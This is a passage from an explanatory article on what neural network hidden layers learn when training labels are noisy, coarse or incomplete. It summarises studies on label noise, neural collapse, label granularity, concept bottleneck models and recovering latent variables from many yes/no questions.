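| Tree | Metres east, north | Nearest on the map | Its rank by east alone | Nearest by east alone | Its rank on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2 | tree 2 | 0 | tree 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | tree 1 | 1 | tree 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 12 | tree 4 | 1 | tree 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5, 10 | tree 3 | 0 | tree 3 | 0 |

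With four items, the factor in front of the sum is 1/4, so Δ(A → B) = 2/4 = 0.5 and Δ(B → A) = 4/4 = 1. The map predicts neighbours in the eastward positions better than the eastward positions predict neighbours on the map, so the map is the more informative representation. Umar and colleagues did the same calculation with 2,000 test images instead of trees and a layer's activations instead of coordinates.

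### Clean hidden layers, damaged outputs

In very wide networks, moderate label noise hardly affected the last hidden layer. As the networks got wider, the imbalance between representations learned from clean and noisy labels, measured in both directions, fell towards zero. But the networks trained on noisy labels still made more mistakes on test images.

The difference between clean and noisy labels appeared in the last step, where the network turns its hidden representation into ten scores, one for each category. Two wide networks that started from different random weights ended up with almost equivalent scores when trained on clean labels, but not when trained on noisy ones, even though the wrong labels were the same for both networks. The imbalance from the hidden layer to the scores was close to zero for clean labels and clearly higher for noisy ones. In the convolutional network, which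 has four hidden stages, the damage appeared only in the scores, and the last hidden layer was largely unaffected.

In very small networks, the hidden representations were slightly more informative when some labels were wrong. Label noise also lowered these networks' test error on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Umar and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as regularisation here, because small networks easily get stuck in poor solutions. Once a network had more weights than training examples, clean labels gave the more informative representation. In the widest networks, the difference disappeared.

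The most important limit on this finding is that the noise may have done little harm to the hidden layer partly because training added little to what random weights already provided. A random-feature network keeps its hidden weights at their random starting values and trains only the output layer. If the network is wide enough, its hidden layer combines pixels in enough different ways for the output layer to solve almost any classification task. Umar and colleagues compared their own networks with random features and found that, in the widest MNIST networks, the representation learned from clean labels was nearly equivalent.

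Training on fully random labels can leave a network worse off, even if it is later given correct ones. Umar and colleagues trained MNIST networks with p = 1 and increased the number of weights and training images together, by up to ten times. In the more heavily overparameterised networks, the learned representations became less informative than random features as the scale increased. An output layer trained on correct labels was also less accurate with these representations than with random features, although the gap narrowed in the largest networks.

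These were two basic networks and two easy datasets, but experiments using other methods support the general picture. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several kinds of network on partly shuffled labels, then used a probe to classify new images from the activations of individual hidden layers. The probe, which isn't linear, finds the main directions in which each category's activations vary and assigns a new image to the category whose directions fit best. They built it from the same corrupted labels the network had trained on. With one exception, the probe was more accurate than the network on at least one layer, and in the best case, on pictures of clothing, it was nearly three times as accurate. Probes built from the true labels usually did better still.

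Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked the probes during training in a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. For most networks, the probes' accuracy and the network's own rose together to an early peak and then fell, though probes on the best layers lost less. Even before training, probes on the randomly initialised networks did much better than chance, which matches the random-feature result. In a ResNet with heavily corrupted labels, probes on some early layers were more accurate before training than the network itself ever became. A good probe result after training therefore doesn't show that the network learned the distinction during training.

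Language models can show a similar split between layers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) covers models trained on problems such as addition, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers almost perfectly, but probes could still recover the correct answers to those problems from the hidden layers. The memorised answers emerged in higher layers than the correct ones. The paper suggests that the models first compute the correct answer, then use the intermediate steps of that computation to produce the memorised wrong one.

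It's less clear why exceptions collect in the later layers. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) proposes that the training signal shrinks as it passes backwards through the network, so wrong labels change the early layers less. That can only be part of the answer, because some common network designs keep the signal from shrinking. The oak example suggests another reason. The early layers process every photo, so changing them to fit one exception risks raising the loss on many other photos.

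### Hidden changes before the wrong answers appear

But labelling errors do sometimes affect the last hidden layer. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, compared correctly and wrongly labelled photos inside the same trained network. They treated each photo's activations in the last hidden layer as a point, joined points that were less than a certain distance apart, and gradually increased that distance. As the distance increases, loops of joined points appear and later fill in. Each loop lasts over a range of distances, and the total length of these ranges is called persistence.

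In the main experiment, the researchers randomly relabelled a quarter or half of CIFAR-10's training photos and trained a ResNet on the dataset. After 10 passes through the data, persistence did not detectably differ between correctly labelled and mislabelled photos. After 50 passes, it was 1.29 times as high for the mislabelled photos when a quarter had been relabelled, and 1.37 times as high when half had been. Growing activations could have caused part of this difference, but it remained in measures that are insensitive to overall scale.

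At that point the network gave the assigned wrong answer for only 7–11% of the mislabelled photos and still gave the original, correct answer for 71–79%. The wrong labels had changed the hidden layer before most of them had changed the network's answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have underestimated their effect.

It is unclear what the loops mean. Sun and colleagues compared each group with artificial points that had the same class averages and spread, and found no difference in the remaining persistence. The effect might therefore come from simpler changes in how the classes are spread out, such as mislabelled photos scattering more widely. The two groups also contained different mixtures of categories. The effect of noise varied across networks, lowering persistence early in training on images but raising it in a text classifier. The average size of the activations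 was a slightly better guide to the amount of noise than persistence.

This doesn't directly contradict Umar and colleagues, because they compared neighbours among new images in extremely wide networks, while Sun and colleagues looked at the mislabelled training photos in a standard network. But it means developers can't assume the last hidden layer is clean without checking.

### Errors that real annotators make

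Most of these experiments used artificial errors. To compare these with real errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos, with three workers per photo (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*). A single worker's label differed from the official one about 18% of the time.

Workers' labelling mistakes depended on the photo. They often confused trucks with cars and animals with other animals. Wei and colleagues also divided the photos within each category into five clusters of similar images, and found that the pattern of mistakes varied between clusters far more than chance could explain.

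They then trained networks on the workers' labels and on artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between categories, but with the errors scattered at random within each category. The table shows accuracy on new photos after ordinary training. Accuracy with correct labels was 92.9%.

| Label used for each photo | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with matched artificial errors |
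|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker's answer | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human errors did several times as much damage as artificial errors when only 9% of labels were wrong. The networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong artificial ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous photos, where the image partly supports the wrong answer. A network that learns a wrong label for a truck that looks like a car will probably apply it to other trucks that look like cars, much as the ResNet did with cats.

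Later studies found a difference in the same direction. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) used the first workers' labels to estimate how much a network's prediction of each label depended on having that photo in its training set. This dependence was low for fewer wrong human labels than wrong artificial ones, so networks relied on memorising human errors more often. *AlleNoise* (2024) found that text classifiers also memorised real labelling errors more than several kinds of artificial error, and that existing methods for handling noise worked poorly on them.

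The gap can be small. Wei and colleagues tested DivideMix, a method that separates labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. It still learns from the photos with suspect labels, but without using those labels. Its accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point between human and artificial errors, and it reached 92.6% when 40% of the labels were wrong. On a version of the dataset with 100 categories, the gap for ordinary training was 1.2 points.

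Even these human errors were rarely shared by all three workers. All three gave the same answer for 60.3% of the photos and the correct answer for 59.8%, so they agreed on a wrong answer for only about 0.5%. The experiments therefore show what happens when some annotators mislabel a photo and others don't, but they provide little evidence about photos that everyone mislabels in the same way.

### Retraining only the last layer

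If most of the damage from random errors is in the last layer, developers could keep the rest of the network and retrain that layer on a small set of carefully checked labels. In a yes/no classifier whose last hidden layer has 512 activations, the last layer has only 513 weights. A few thousand correct labels may be enough to set them, whereas retraining the whole network could require far more.

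Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes built from true labels show that this can work, since they read the answer from unchanged hidden layers. In the follow-up, the researchers replaced the network's last-layer weights with those of a linear probe built from the corrupted labels. In many cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training or any correct labels.

Retraining the last layer can only use distinctions that the last hidden layer already contains. Umar and colleagues' networks trained on fully random labels are a bad starting point because their hidden layers were worse than random ones. Developers can train the same kind of last layer on an untrained or separately pretrained network and compare the results. If the original network does no better, its hidden layers haven't contributed anything useful.

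Errors that annotators share may not produce any of the symptoms of random noise. Suppose every annotator labels convincing plastic trees "yes". The network can fit these labels with the same trunk and leaf features it uses for living trees, so it learns them along with the main pattern. There may be no later stage of memorisation for early stopping to prevent, in which case the mistake would remain. DivideMix wouldn't necessarily help either, because the wrong labels fit the pattern the network learns first and so don't look suspect.

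A network can lower its loss by telling cats from other animals even when annotators mislabel 30% of the cats. But if annotators label all plastic trees and all living trees yes, telling the two apart does not lower its loss, so the hidden layers may not represent the difference. They may still do so if pretraining or the images themselves make the difference easy to represent, and a last layer retrained on the right labels can then use it.

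## Distinctions finer than the labels, and distinctions that are lost

The label "tree" covers both oaks and palms. A network trained on this label gets a yes for both, but may still represent the difference between them.

A network can "know" this difference in several senses. The difference is present in the representation if a linear probe, trained on photos labelled "oak" and "palm", can read it from the activations. It can be found without further labels if the activations for oaks and palms form clearly separate groups. The network uses it to answer if changing that part of the representation also changes the answers, which is Freiesleben's stricter test. A difference that is present may still be hard to find without labels, and even one that is easy to find may not affect the answers.

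### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether a network keeps distinctions that its labels remove. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it fitted the training data.

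To look for the original classes, they used the activations in the last hidden layer:

1. They reduced each photo's activations to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that draws a flat map of complicated data and tries to keep close neighbours together.
2. Within each merged class, they used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of compact groups, to find two groups.
3. They treated the resulting ten groups as labels and trained a linear probe to predict them from the network's activations.
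4. They tested the probe on new photos, using the original ten classes as the right answers.

The probe classified more than 93% of the test photos correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A network that always recognised the correct pair but guessed within it would have scored 50%.

The procedure used some outside information. Yang and colleagues set k-means to find two groups in each merged class because they knew each contained two original classes. The groups also had no names, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best score. In practice, one typical labelled photo from each pair would be enough to name both groups.

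In 2016, Huh and colleagues defined 127 broad categories for ImageNet, which normally has 1,000. *Grafit* (2020) trained networks on those broad categories, then tested the networks on finer categories that were not used as training labels.

### What neural collapse leaves out

The recovery of the ten classes seems to conflict with neural collapse, a well-known finding about trained networks. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues reported that if training continues after a network has fitted every label, the last-layer activations of all training photos with the same label move towards a single point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. If the activations for all the airplane and dog photos were at exactly the same point, no probe could separate the two classes.

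Researchers measure collapse by comparing the variance of activations within each label with the variance between the labels' averages. Suppose a single activation averages 10 for one label and −10 for another, and each label covers two kinds of photo, one centred 0.1 above the label's average and the other 0.1 below it. The variance within each label is then about 0.01 and the variance between the averages is 100, so the ratio is only 0.0001, which indicates almost complete collapse. But a probe can still easily separate the two kinds if photos of the same kind typically vary by 0.01, because the centres of the two kinds are 0.2 apart, 20 times that variation.

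Yang and colleagues found that their network's activations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but that each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

The usual theoretical explanation of neural collapse doesn't account for this because it is based on the assumption that training can set each photo's activations freely. The calculation then uses only the photo's label, not its content. A real network has to compute the activations from the photo, using the same weights for every photo.

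The photos' influence also appeared earlier in training than the labels'. The activations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and the pairs drew together later. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each of the ten classes into two labels. The network again formed ten clusters first and separated the 20 labels later. Nothing visible in the photos corresponds to a random split, so the network has to memorise it, much as it memorises random labelling errors.

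### Why similar photos stay together

Two photos of airplanes have similar edges and shapes, so a network gives them similar activations. This is still true when airplanes and dogs have the same label. The network must give both the same answer, but it can do so from different activations. Suppose its output is the sum of two hidden activations. If airplanes produce 4 and 1 and dogs produce 1 and 4, the output is 5 for both, but their hidden activations still differ.

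Yang and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified case. Their inputs come from four groups, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1, and the network has one hidden layer whose activations add up to the output. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the inputs to a neuron's weights, and inputs that the neuron already responds to strongly count for more in that sum. A neuron that starts out slightly more responsive to one group therefore tends to become more specialised in it. After training, inputs from the same group have much more similar hidden activations than inputs from different groups with the same label.

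The proof assumes that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, and that training runs for a particular length of time. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNets and in DenseNets, another common type of image network, but not in VGG, an older design. The effect was stronger under some training settings than others.

Whether a network learns distinctions finer than its labels also depends on how different the merged classes are. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes. In one category of vehicles, the network's activations separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. The network also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the researchers instead merged the 100 classes at random, the network separated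 the original classes much better.

Merging unrelated classes may make recovery easier for another reason. Airplanes and dogs have little in common that distinguishes them from the other eight classes, so a network probably has to detect each separately to recognise the pair. The theorem similarly requires that the averages of its four groups share no direction. Members of a human category usually do share features. Oaks and palms both have trunks, so a network could label both as trees without learning what sets them apart.

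### When a common feature is enough

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, studied categories whose members share an obvious feature. Label granularity is how finely the labels divide the inputs. For example, "oak" and "palm" are finer labels than "tree".

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of photos of ten tree species, along with photos of other things. Every tree has a visible trunk, and each species has its own leaf shape. If the only label is "tree", a network can get almost every photo right by detecting trunks. Once its output for trees reaches 0.99, each yes label pushes the score up with a strength of only 0.01, so further training does little to teach the network leaf shapes.

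If the labels name the species, a network that detects only trunks can do no better than give each species a probability of 0.1. Its average loss on the trees is then −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and it can reduce this only by learning to distinguish the species.

If a wall hides the trunk in a photo, the network trained on "tree" may have no other feature to use, while the one trained on species can recognise the leaves. Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a small network. In their model, each easy image contains a common feature and a feature specific to its subclass, while hard images lack the common feature and contain distracting patterns. When the network trains on easy images with coarse labels, it learns only the common features well. Finer labels help it learn the rarer, subclass-specific features too, which improves its accuracy on hard images.

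The two theorems reach different conclusions because they assume different things about the data. Yang and colleagues assume that the groups share nothing except their label, while Hong and colleagues assume that a common feature solves the task for most images. A real category may have several common features of varying strength, so neither theorem settles how much a network will learn about the category's subclasses.

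Hong and colleagues also tested label granularity on real photos. They pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet21k, a larger collection with a hierarchy of categories, and then trained it further on the standard ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 categories. The most specific pretraining labels gave the best results. With only about 1,000 pretraining categories, the network was hardly more accurate than one trained directly on the standard dataset, even though the pretraining set had about ten times as many images.

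The improvement from finer labels was gradual, and networks pretrained on coarse labels could already classify many of the photos. Experiments on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photos, showed that fine labels help only if they also divide the images meaningfully and match the final task. Splitting the tree photos into two arbitrary groups would add labels without teaching the network to distinguish leaf shapes.

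### Features that training suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens to image features that are unrelated to the label. They generated images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks (ResNet-50 and AlexNet) to classify one of the three. They then trained linear probes to read all three features from the networks' activations.

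Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could identify many features in an untrained AlexNet. A probe on the last convolutional layer identified an object's colour perfectly. For pictures of large letters made of small ones, a probe on the same layer identified either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Training made the labelled feature easier for a probe to read, unless the probe already read it perfectly. It made the other two features harder to read, though the probe's accuracy on them stayed above chance. A network trained to recognise shape therefore lost some, but not all, of its information about colour.

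Training can also make a feature harder to read from a network, even when the feature predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour match exactly, so a network could use either one to predict the label. The networks strongly favoured colour, and in some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture matched instead, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, the networks favoured the feature that had been easier to read from the untrained network.

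Networks can also suppress a more reliable feature. In another test, each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros that contained two features. The network could compute the easier feature with a single weighted sum, but not the harder one, which depended on whether exactly one of two conditions was true. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easier one did. In some cases, the networks suppressed the harder feature in favour of the easier one, even though the easier one predicted the label less well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends this work to other influences, including the order in which a network learns features.

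These experiments make it hard to predict which unlabelled distinctions a network will keep. The network kept the difference between airplanes and dogs when they had the same label, but recognising each of them helped it to predict that label. Colour doesn't help a network to classify shapes, so training didn't push the network to preserve it.

### What 112 yes/no questions leave out

Developers sometimes ask annotators yes/no questions about many narrower properties instead of one broad category. A concept bottleneck model first estimates the answers to such questions about an image, for example whether a bird has a curved beak, and then uses those estimates to predict the bird's species. People can inspect and correct the estimates.

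The standard test for these models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. One Mechanical Turk worker per photo described the bird's visible attributes, and researchers usually keep 112 of these attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a model can learn from the attribute labels.

Only one worker labelled each photo, so there is no second answer to check for mistakes. One photo shows only a bird's head, but its labels include attributes of the body and tail. Researchers often try to remove such errors by taking a majority vote across all photos of a species and giving each photo the result. These species-level labels match the workers' original answers about 82% of the time, and only 84% of the time when the workers were certain.

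The workers were not necessarily wrong in the remaining 18% of cases, since a photo may hide the wing, or a male may look different from a female of the same species. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker recorded an attribute that the species-level label marks as absent. A majority vote can therefore replace a correct description of one bird with a description of the typical bird of its species.

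Saralajew and colleagues then tried to predict the species from the workers' 112 answers, without the photo. The best of three types of classifier was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the answers are informative, but they miss a lot. Some of them are wrong, and a yes to "curved beak" doesn't record how curved the beak is. There are enough questions, since even eight yes/no answers have 256 possible combinations and there are only 200 species.

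The next table compares this result with models that start from the photo. The local-patch model estimates each attribute from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch. The concept embedding model is a more flexible bottleneck model that stores extra numbers for each attribute and uses them to predict the species.

| Basis for predicting the species | Trained on workers' answers | Trained on species-level labels |
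|---|---|---|
| The 112 answers alone | 37.5% | not tested |
| Attribute scores from local patches | 25.2% | 42.8% |
| Concept bottleneck model, whole photo | 58.2% | 72.6% |
| Concept embedding model, whole photo | 67.5% | 76.9% |

The researchers didn't test the species-level answers alone because every photo of a species has the same set of answers, so a classifier could just look up which species each set belongs to.

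With the workers' answers as training labels, both whole-photo models were far more accurate than a classifier restricted to those answers. They also had the species names to learn from, and they could use details of the photo that the attribute labels leave out. The classifier's 37.5% isn't a strict limit even for a bottleneck model whose attribute scores carry only information about those attributes, because such a model might correct a worker's mistake or estimate how curved a beak is.

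To check how much the rest of the photo contributes, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photo each attribute score could depend on. They trained these models only on species-level attribute labels. Species predictions based on the scores were 72% accurate when the network could use the whole photo, 43% with 33-pixel patches, 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Smaller patches also made the attribute scores less accurate, so part of the drop came from patches too small to show a wing pattern or a beak.

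### Answers that bypass the named attributes

The concept embedding model used information about the species that its attribute scores don't show. When trained on the workers' answers, it identified the species correctly 67.5% of the time. A linear probe that used only its 112 scores was correct 52.2% of the time, while a probe that used its extra internal numbers reached 68.6%.

The scores also carried more information than a yes or no. Rounding each one to yes or no lowered the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8% and the ordinary bottleneck model's from 57.2% to 52.1%. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report more leakage from yes/no scores than from graded ones, but Saralajew and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule. With species-level labels,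 rounding made almost no difference, because even a set of yes/no answers can identify the species.

Species-level labels also changed which parts of a photo the local-patch model relied on. When every photo of a species has the label "brown wing", the easiest way to predict the label is often to recognise the species from its head, which works even when the wing is hidden. With these labels, the score for a body attribute peaked near the correct part of the bird only 18% of the time, compared with 46% using the workers' answers for each photo.

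To test which parts of a photo affected the concept embedding model, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that an attribute refers to. The attribute's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the tests, so the blurred part often affected the prediction even though the score meant to represent it hardly changed.

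### Unlabelled doesn't mean absent

With thousands of possible attributes, nobody can check every one in every photo, so developers have to decide what to do with the unchecked ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) labeled ImageNet photos using a list of 4,751 concepts and an object detector instead of people. For each photo, the detector looked only for concepts that a language model had listed for that photo's category. The researchers recorded every other concept as a no.

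Suppose leaves are visible in 1,000 photos but the detector checks for them in only 300. Even if it makes no mistakes in those 300, the other 700 get the label "no leaves". A network that can't distinguish the checked photos from the rest minimises its loss by outputting 0.3 for photos with leaves. If it can recognise the categories the detector checked, it can lower its loss further by predicting leaves only in those, so its "leaves" score would partly measure the photo's category.

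Shi and colleagues asked people to check a sample of 453 concept–photo pairs from 151 photos. People judged that 90.7% of the concepts the detector had found were present, as were 72.9% of the sampled concepts that the detector hadn't looked for but the model had scored highly. This shows that many of the recorded noes were wrong, although the 72.9% can't be generalized to all unchecked concepts because the researchers deliberately sampled high scores.

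The researchers also trained a model that ignored the unchecked concepts when calculating its loss. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.4%, compared with 81.9% for the model that treated them as absent. But it gave high scores to an average of 106 more unchecked concepts per photo than the other model did.

Those scores affected its answers. When the researchers removed the unchecked concepts, 30.6% of its predictions changed, although its accuracy fell only to 80.9%. Removing them from the other model raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. That increase isn't available in normal use, because choosing which concepts to remove requires knowing the photo's true category, and the choice gives the model a hint about it.

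Shi and colleagues recommend leaving unchecked concepts out of the loss. For human labels, this means recording "not asked" separately from "no". Otherwise, the network learns that a property is absent from photos that nobody checked for it.

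## Recovering hidden variables from many yes/no questions

Several yes/no questions about the same input can make a network represent a quantity that no label records. Suppose annotators say whether each plant is taller than a door and whether its trunk is thicker than an arm, but never give its height in metres. In a foggy photo the answers are uncertain, so the network's best output for each question is a probability. For the door question, this probability is close to 1 if the plant looks far taller than a door and close to one half if it looks about as tall. A network that gets these probabilities right needs some measure of height.

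The network trained on merged classes kept distinctions that its labels didn't require. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives conditions under which a network has to represent the unlabelled variables.

### Questions as cuts through a space

If D latent variables describe an input, the input is a point in a space with D dimensions. For plants, one dimension might be height and another trunk width. Each question cuts this space in two with a straight line, or with a flat plane if there are three variables. The true answer is yes when

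c · x > b,

where x is the point, c is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the cut, and b is the cut's position along that arrow.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network receives noisy observations of the point. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ shifts each coordinate, and a fixed function then turns the result into the network's input, much as a camera turns a scene into pixels. The function can be complicated, but it never gives two different points the same input.
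- There are at least as many questions as latent variables.
- The cuts together span the space, which means that moving the point in any direction changes its distance to at least one cut.
- For each question, the network outputs the correct probability of a yes, given what it has observed.

If plants vary in trunk width as well as height, asking whether a plant is taller than 2, 5 and 8 metres doesn't satisfy the third condition, because changing the width doesn't change the plant's distance from any of the three cutoffs.

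Vafidis and colleagues prove that when all four conditions hold, the network's activations contain the best available estimate of the point. If the network uses a standard S-shaped output function, a linear probe can read this estimate almost exactly. If there are also many more questions than variables and the cuts are placed randomly, the directions that encode different variables are at right angles, so a change in height doesn't affect the reading of width.

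The noise in this set-up affects only the inputs. Every label is correct for the true point.

### From probabilities to a position

Suppose the network receives t observations of the same point. The best estimate of the point is their average, m, and the noise that remains in each coordinate is s = σ/√t. The signed distance from m to a cut is k = c · m − b, which is positive on the yes side. If every position was equally likely beforehand, the correct probability is

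P(yes) = Φ(k/s),

where Φ(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below u. Each probability corresponds to exactly one distance, so the formula also works in reverse:

k = s × Φ⁻¹(P(yes)).

Since c · m = k + b, each question gives one linear equation for the coordinates of m. If the cuts span the space, the equations have only one solution. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to working out a position from its distances to several phone masts.

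Suppose there are two variables and two perpendicular cuts through the origin, and the questions are whether x₁ is positive and whether x₂ is positive. With σ = 0.2 and four observations, s is 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If the network outputs 0.977 and 0.159, Φ⁻¹ gives about 2 and −1, and multiplying by s gives distances of about 0.2 and −0.1. Because both cuts pass through the origin, these distances are the coordinates of m.

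A linear probe can do nearly the same calculation. Most networks use the logistic function instead of Φ to turn a raw score into a probability, but the two curves almost match after rescaling. The raw scores for 0.977 and 0.159 are 3.75 and −1.67. Multiplying them by s and by 0.5886, the constant Vafidis and colleagues found to fit best, gives 0.22 and −0.10. The raw scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so a probe on that layer can recover the position.

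The calculation fails without noise, because the correct outputs are then exactly 1 and 0 for every point with positive x₁ and negative x₂. They show which quarter of the space the point is in, but not where in that quarter.

Suppose there is a third variable, x₃, that neither question depends on. The points (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) both give 0.977 and 0.159, so the answers carry no information about x₃. More questions about x₁ and x₂ wouldn't help, but we can recover x₃ from a question that combines it with a known variable. If the network also has to predict whether x₁ + x₃ is positive, and outputs 0.760, the distance to that cut is 0.071, so x₁ + x₃ = 0.071 × √2 = 0.1. Since x₁ is 0.2, x₃ must be −0.1, even though no question was about x₃ alone.

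Without such a question, the labels don't require the network to represent x₃. It may still do so because its input depends on x₃, just as networks trained to recognise shape kept some information about colour.

The proof relies only on the outputs, so it applies to any system that gets the probabilities right. It doesn't show that training will produce such a system. Vafidis and colleagues extend the result to imperfect outputs. If the errors are independent and average zero, the error in the estimated position shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it. But a single network's outputs share most of their layers, so their errors may well be correlated.

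### Training networks on many questions

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data. They chose points with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, added noise with σ = 0.2, and passed each observation through a fixed random network that scrambled the coordinates. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state as each observation arrives, received 20 observations of each point and then answered all the questions. They trained it on the correct yes/no answers with cross-entropy loss.

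The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear probe to read the coordinates from its activations. They trained the probe on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. For two latent variables, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variation in the true coordinates (r² = 0.96). A probe trained on all four quarters reached 0.97. Even a perfect average of the 20 observations would reach only 1 − 0.04/(20 × 0.083), or about 0.976, so the networks were close to the best possible result.

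Only the probe had to generalise to a new region, because the network had trained on the whole space. In a harder test, the two variables were so strongly correlated in the network's training data that some combinations almost never appeared. A probe still recovered both variables well at a correlation of 0.97. Recovery became sharply worse when the correlation was exactly 1, because the variables never differed in the training data.

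The number of questions affected the results much as the theorem predicts. The probes did badly when there were fewer questions than latent variables and improved once there were at least as many, although recurrent networks improved only gradually when there were many variables. Single-layer transformers based on the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on the same simulated data, did almost perfectly as soon as the number of questions matched the number of variables.

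Noise also helped, and recurrent networks trained without it didn't form a two-dimensional map of the variables. Increasing the noise during training made the probes more accurate in the left-out quarter, and networks trained on three questions with extra noise could match networks trained on 12 questions. The extra noise made the networks' yes/no answers less accurate in training, but it made the correct probabilities vary more with distance from the cuts.

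Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to answer only one of two questions at a time, with an input signal indicating which one. This network developed a separate one-dimensional representation for each question, and the two latent variables could no longer be decoded from its activations.

In most human datasets, annotators rarely answer every question about every photo. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that one label per example can be enough. They trained ordinary feedforward networks on yes/no questions defined by random cuts through a space of five latent variables. Training on only one question collapsed the representation to one dimension.

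After the network had trained on eight questions, a linear classifier for a new question, trained on half of the space, was more than 90% accurate in the other half. With nine questions, a linear probe recovered the variables with an r² above 0.8. When each training example had a label for only one of the questions, the networks needed 11 questions to reach the same accuracy and 14 to reach the same r². Their results may differ from the recurrent network's because they had a separate output for each question, while the recurrent network had to switch between questions.

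For a network to recover the latent variables, the questions need to follow them. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into boxes and randomly assigned each box a yes or a no. Networks trained only on such arbitrary questions didn't recover the variables, but networks trained on 15 questions that each split the space with a straight cut did, even when 45 arbitrary questions were added. The straight cuts depend on the same five variables, so one representation can serve them all, whereas each arbitrary question needs its own solution.

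### One question with many possible answers

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that choose one class from many. In its model, each input's latent variables are a point on a sphere. Each class has its own direction, and the points in that class scatter around that direction. All classes are equally common and equally spread out.

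The scatter makes classes overlap, so a given point can belong to more than one class with different probabilities. For two classes A and B with directions v_A and v_B, the log-odds at point z are

ln [P(A | z) / P(B | z)] = κ(v_A − v_B) · z,

where κ measures how tightly the members of each class cluster. This is a linear equation for z, like the equation that each cut supplies. With d latent dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 suitably spread classes to fix the point. A single yes/no question has only two classes and supplies only one equation.

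| | Vafidis and colleagues | Reizinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for each input | Yes or no to several questions | One class out of many |
| Source of uncertainty | Noise in the observations | Overlap between classes |
| Labels needed | At least D questions whose cuts span the space | At least d + 1 classes whose directions differ in every dimension |
| What the network has to represent | The best estimate from the noisy observations | The latent variables, up to a linear transformation |

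In simulations with 100 classes, linear probes explained 99.8% of the variation in five latent variables, but only 82.1% with 20 latent variables. With five variables and much tighter classes (κ = 50 instead of 10), they explained 65.5%. One likely reason for this drop is that tighter classes overlap less, so the probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 and reveal less about position.

Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to name the category of an object in an image and tested whether linear probes could predict its other properties from the networks' activations. On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, probes on a ResNet-18 predicted horizontal and vertical position with a correlation of 0.99 and size with 0.92. On photos of real objects from the MPI3D collection, the correlations were 0.83 for horizontal position and 0.71 for vertical position, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 for probes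 on the raw pixels.

These results show that the information survived training, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so knowing the position doesn't help predict the category. Position is like x₃ in the earlier example, and the network can predict the labels without representing it. An image network may preserve position simply because it processes neighbouring pixels together. Comparing the trained networks with untrained ones, not just with raw pixels, would help show what training added.

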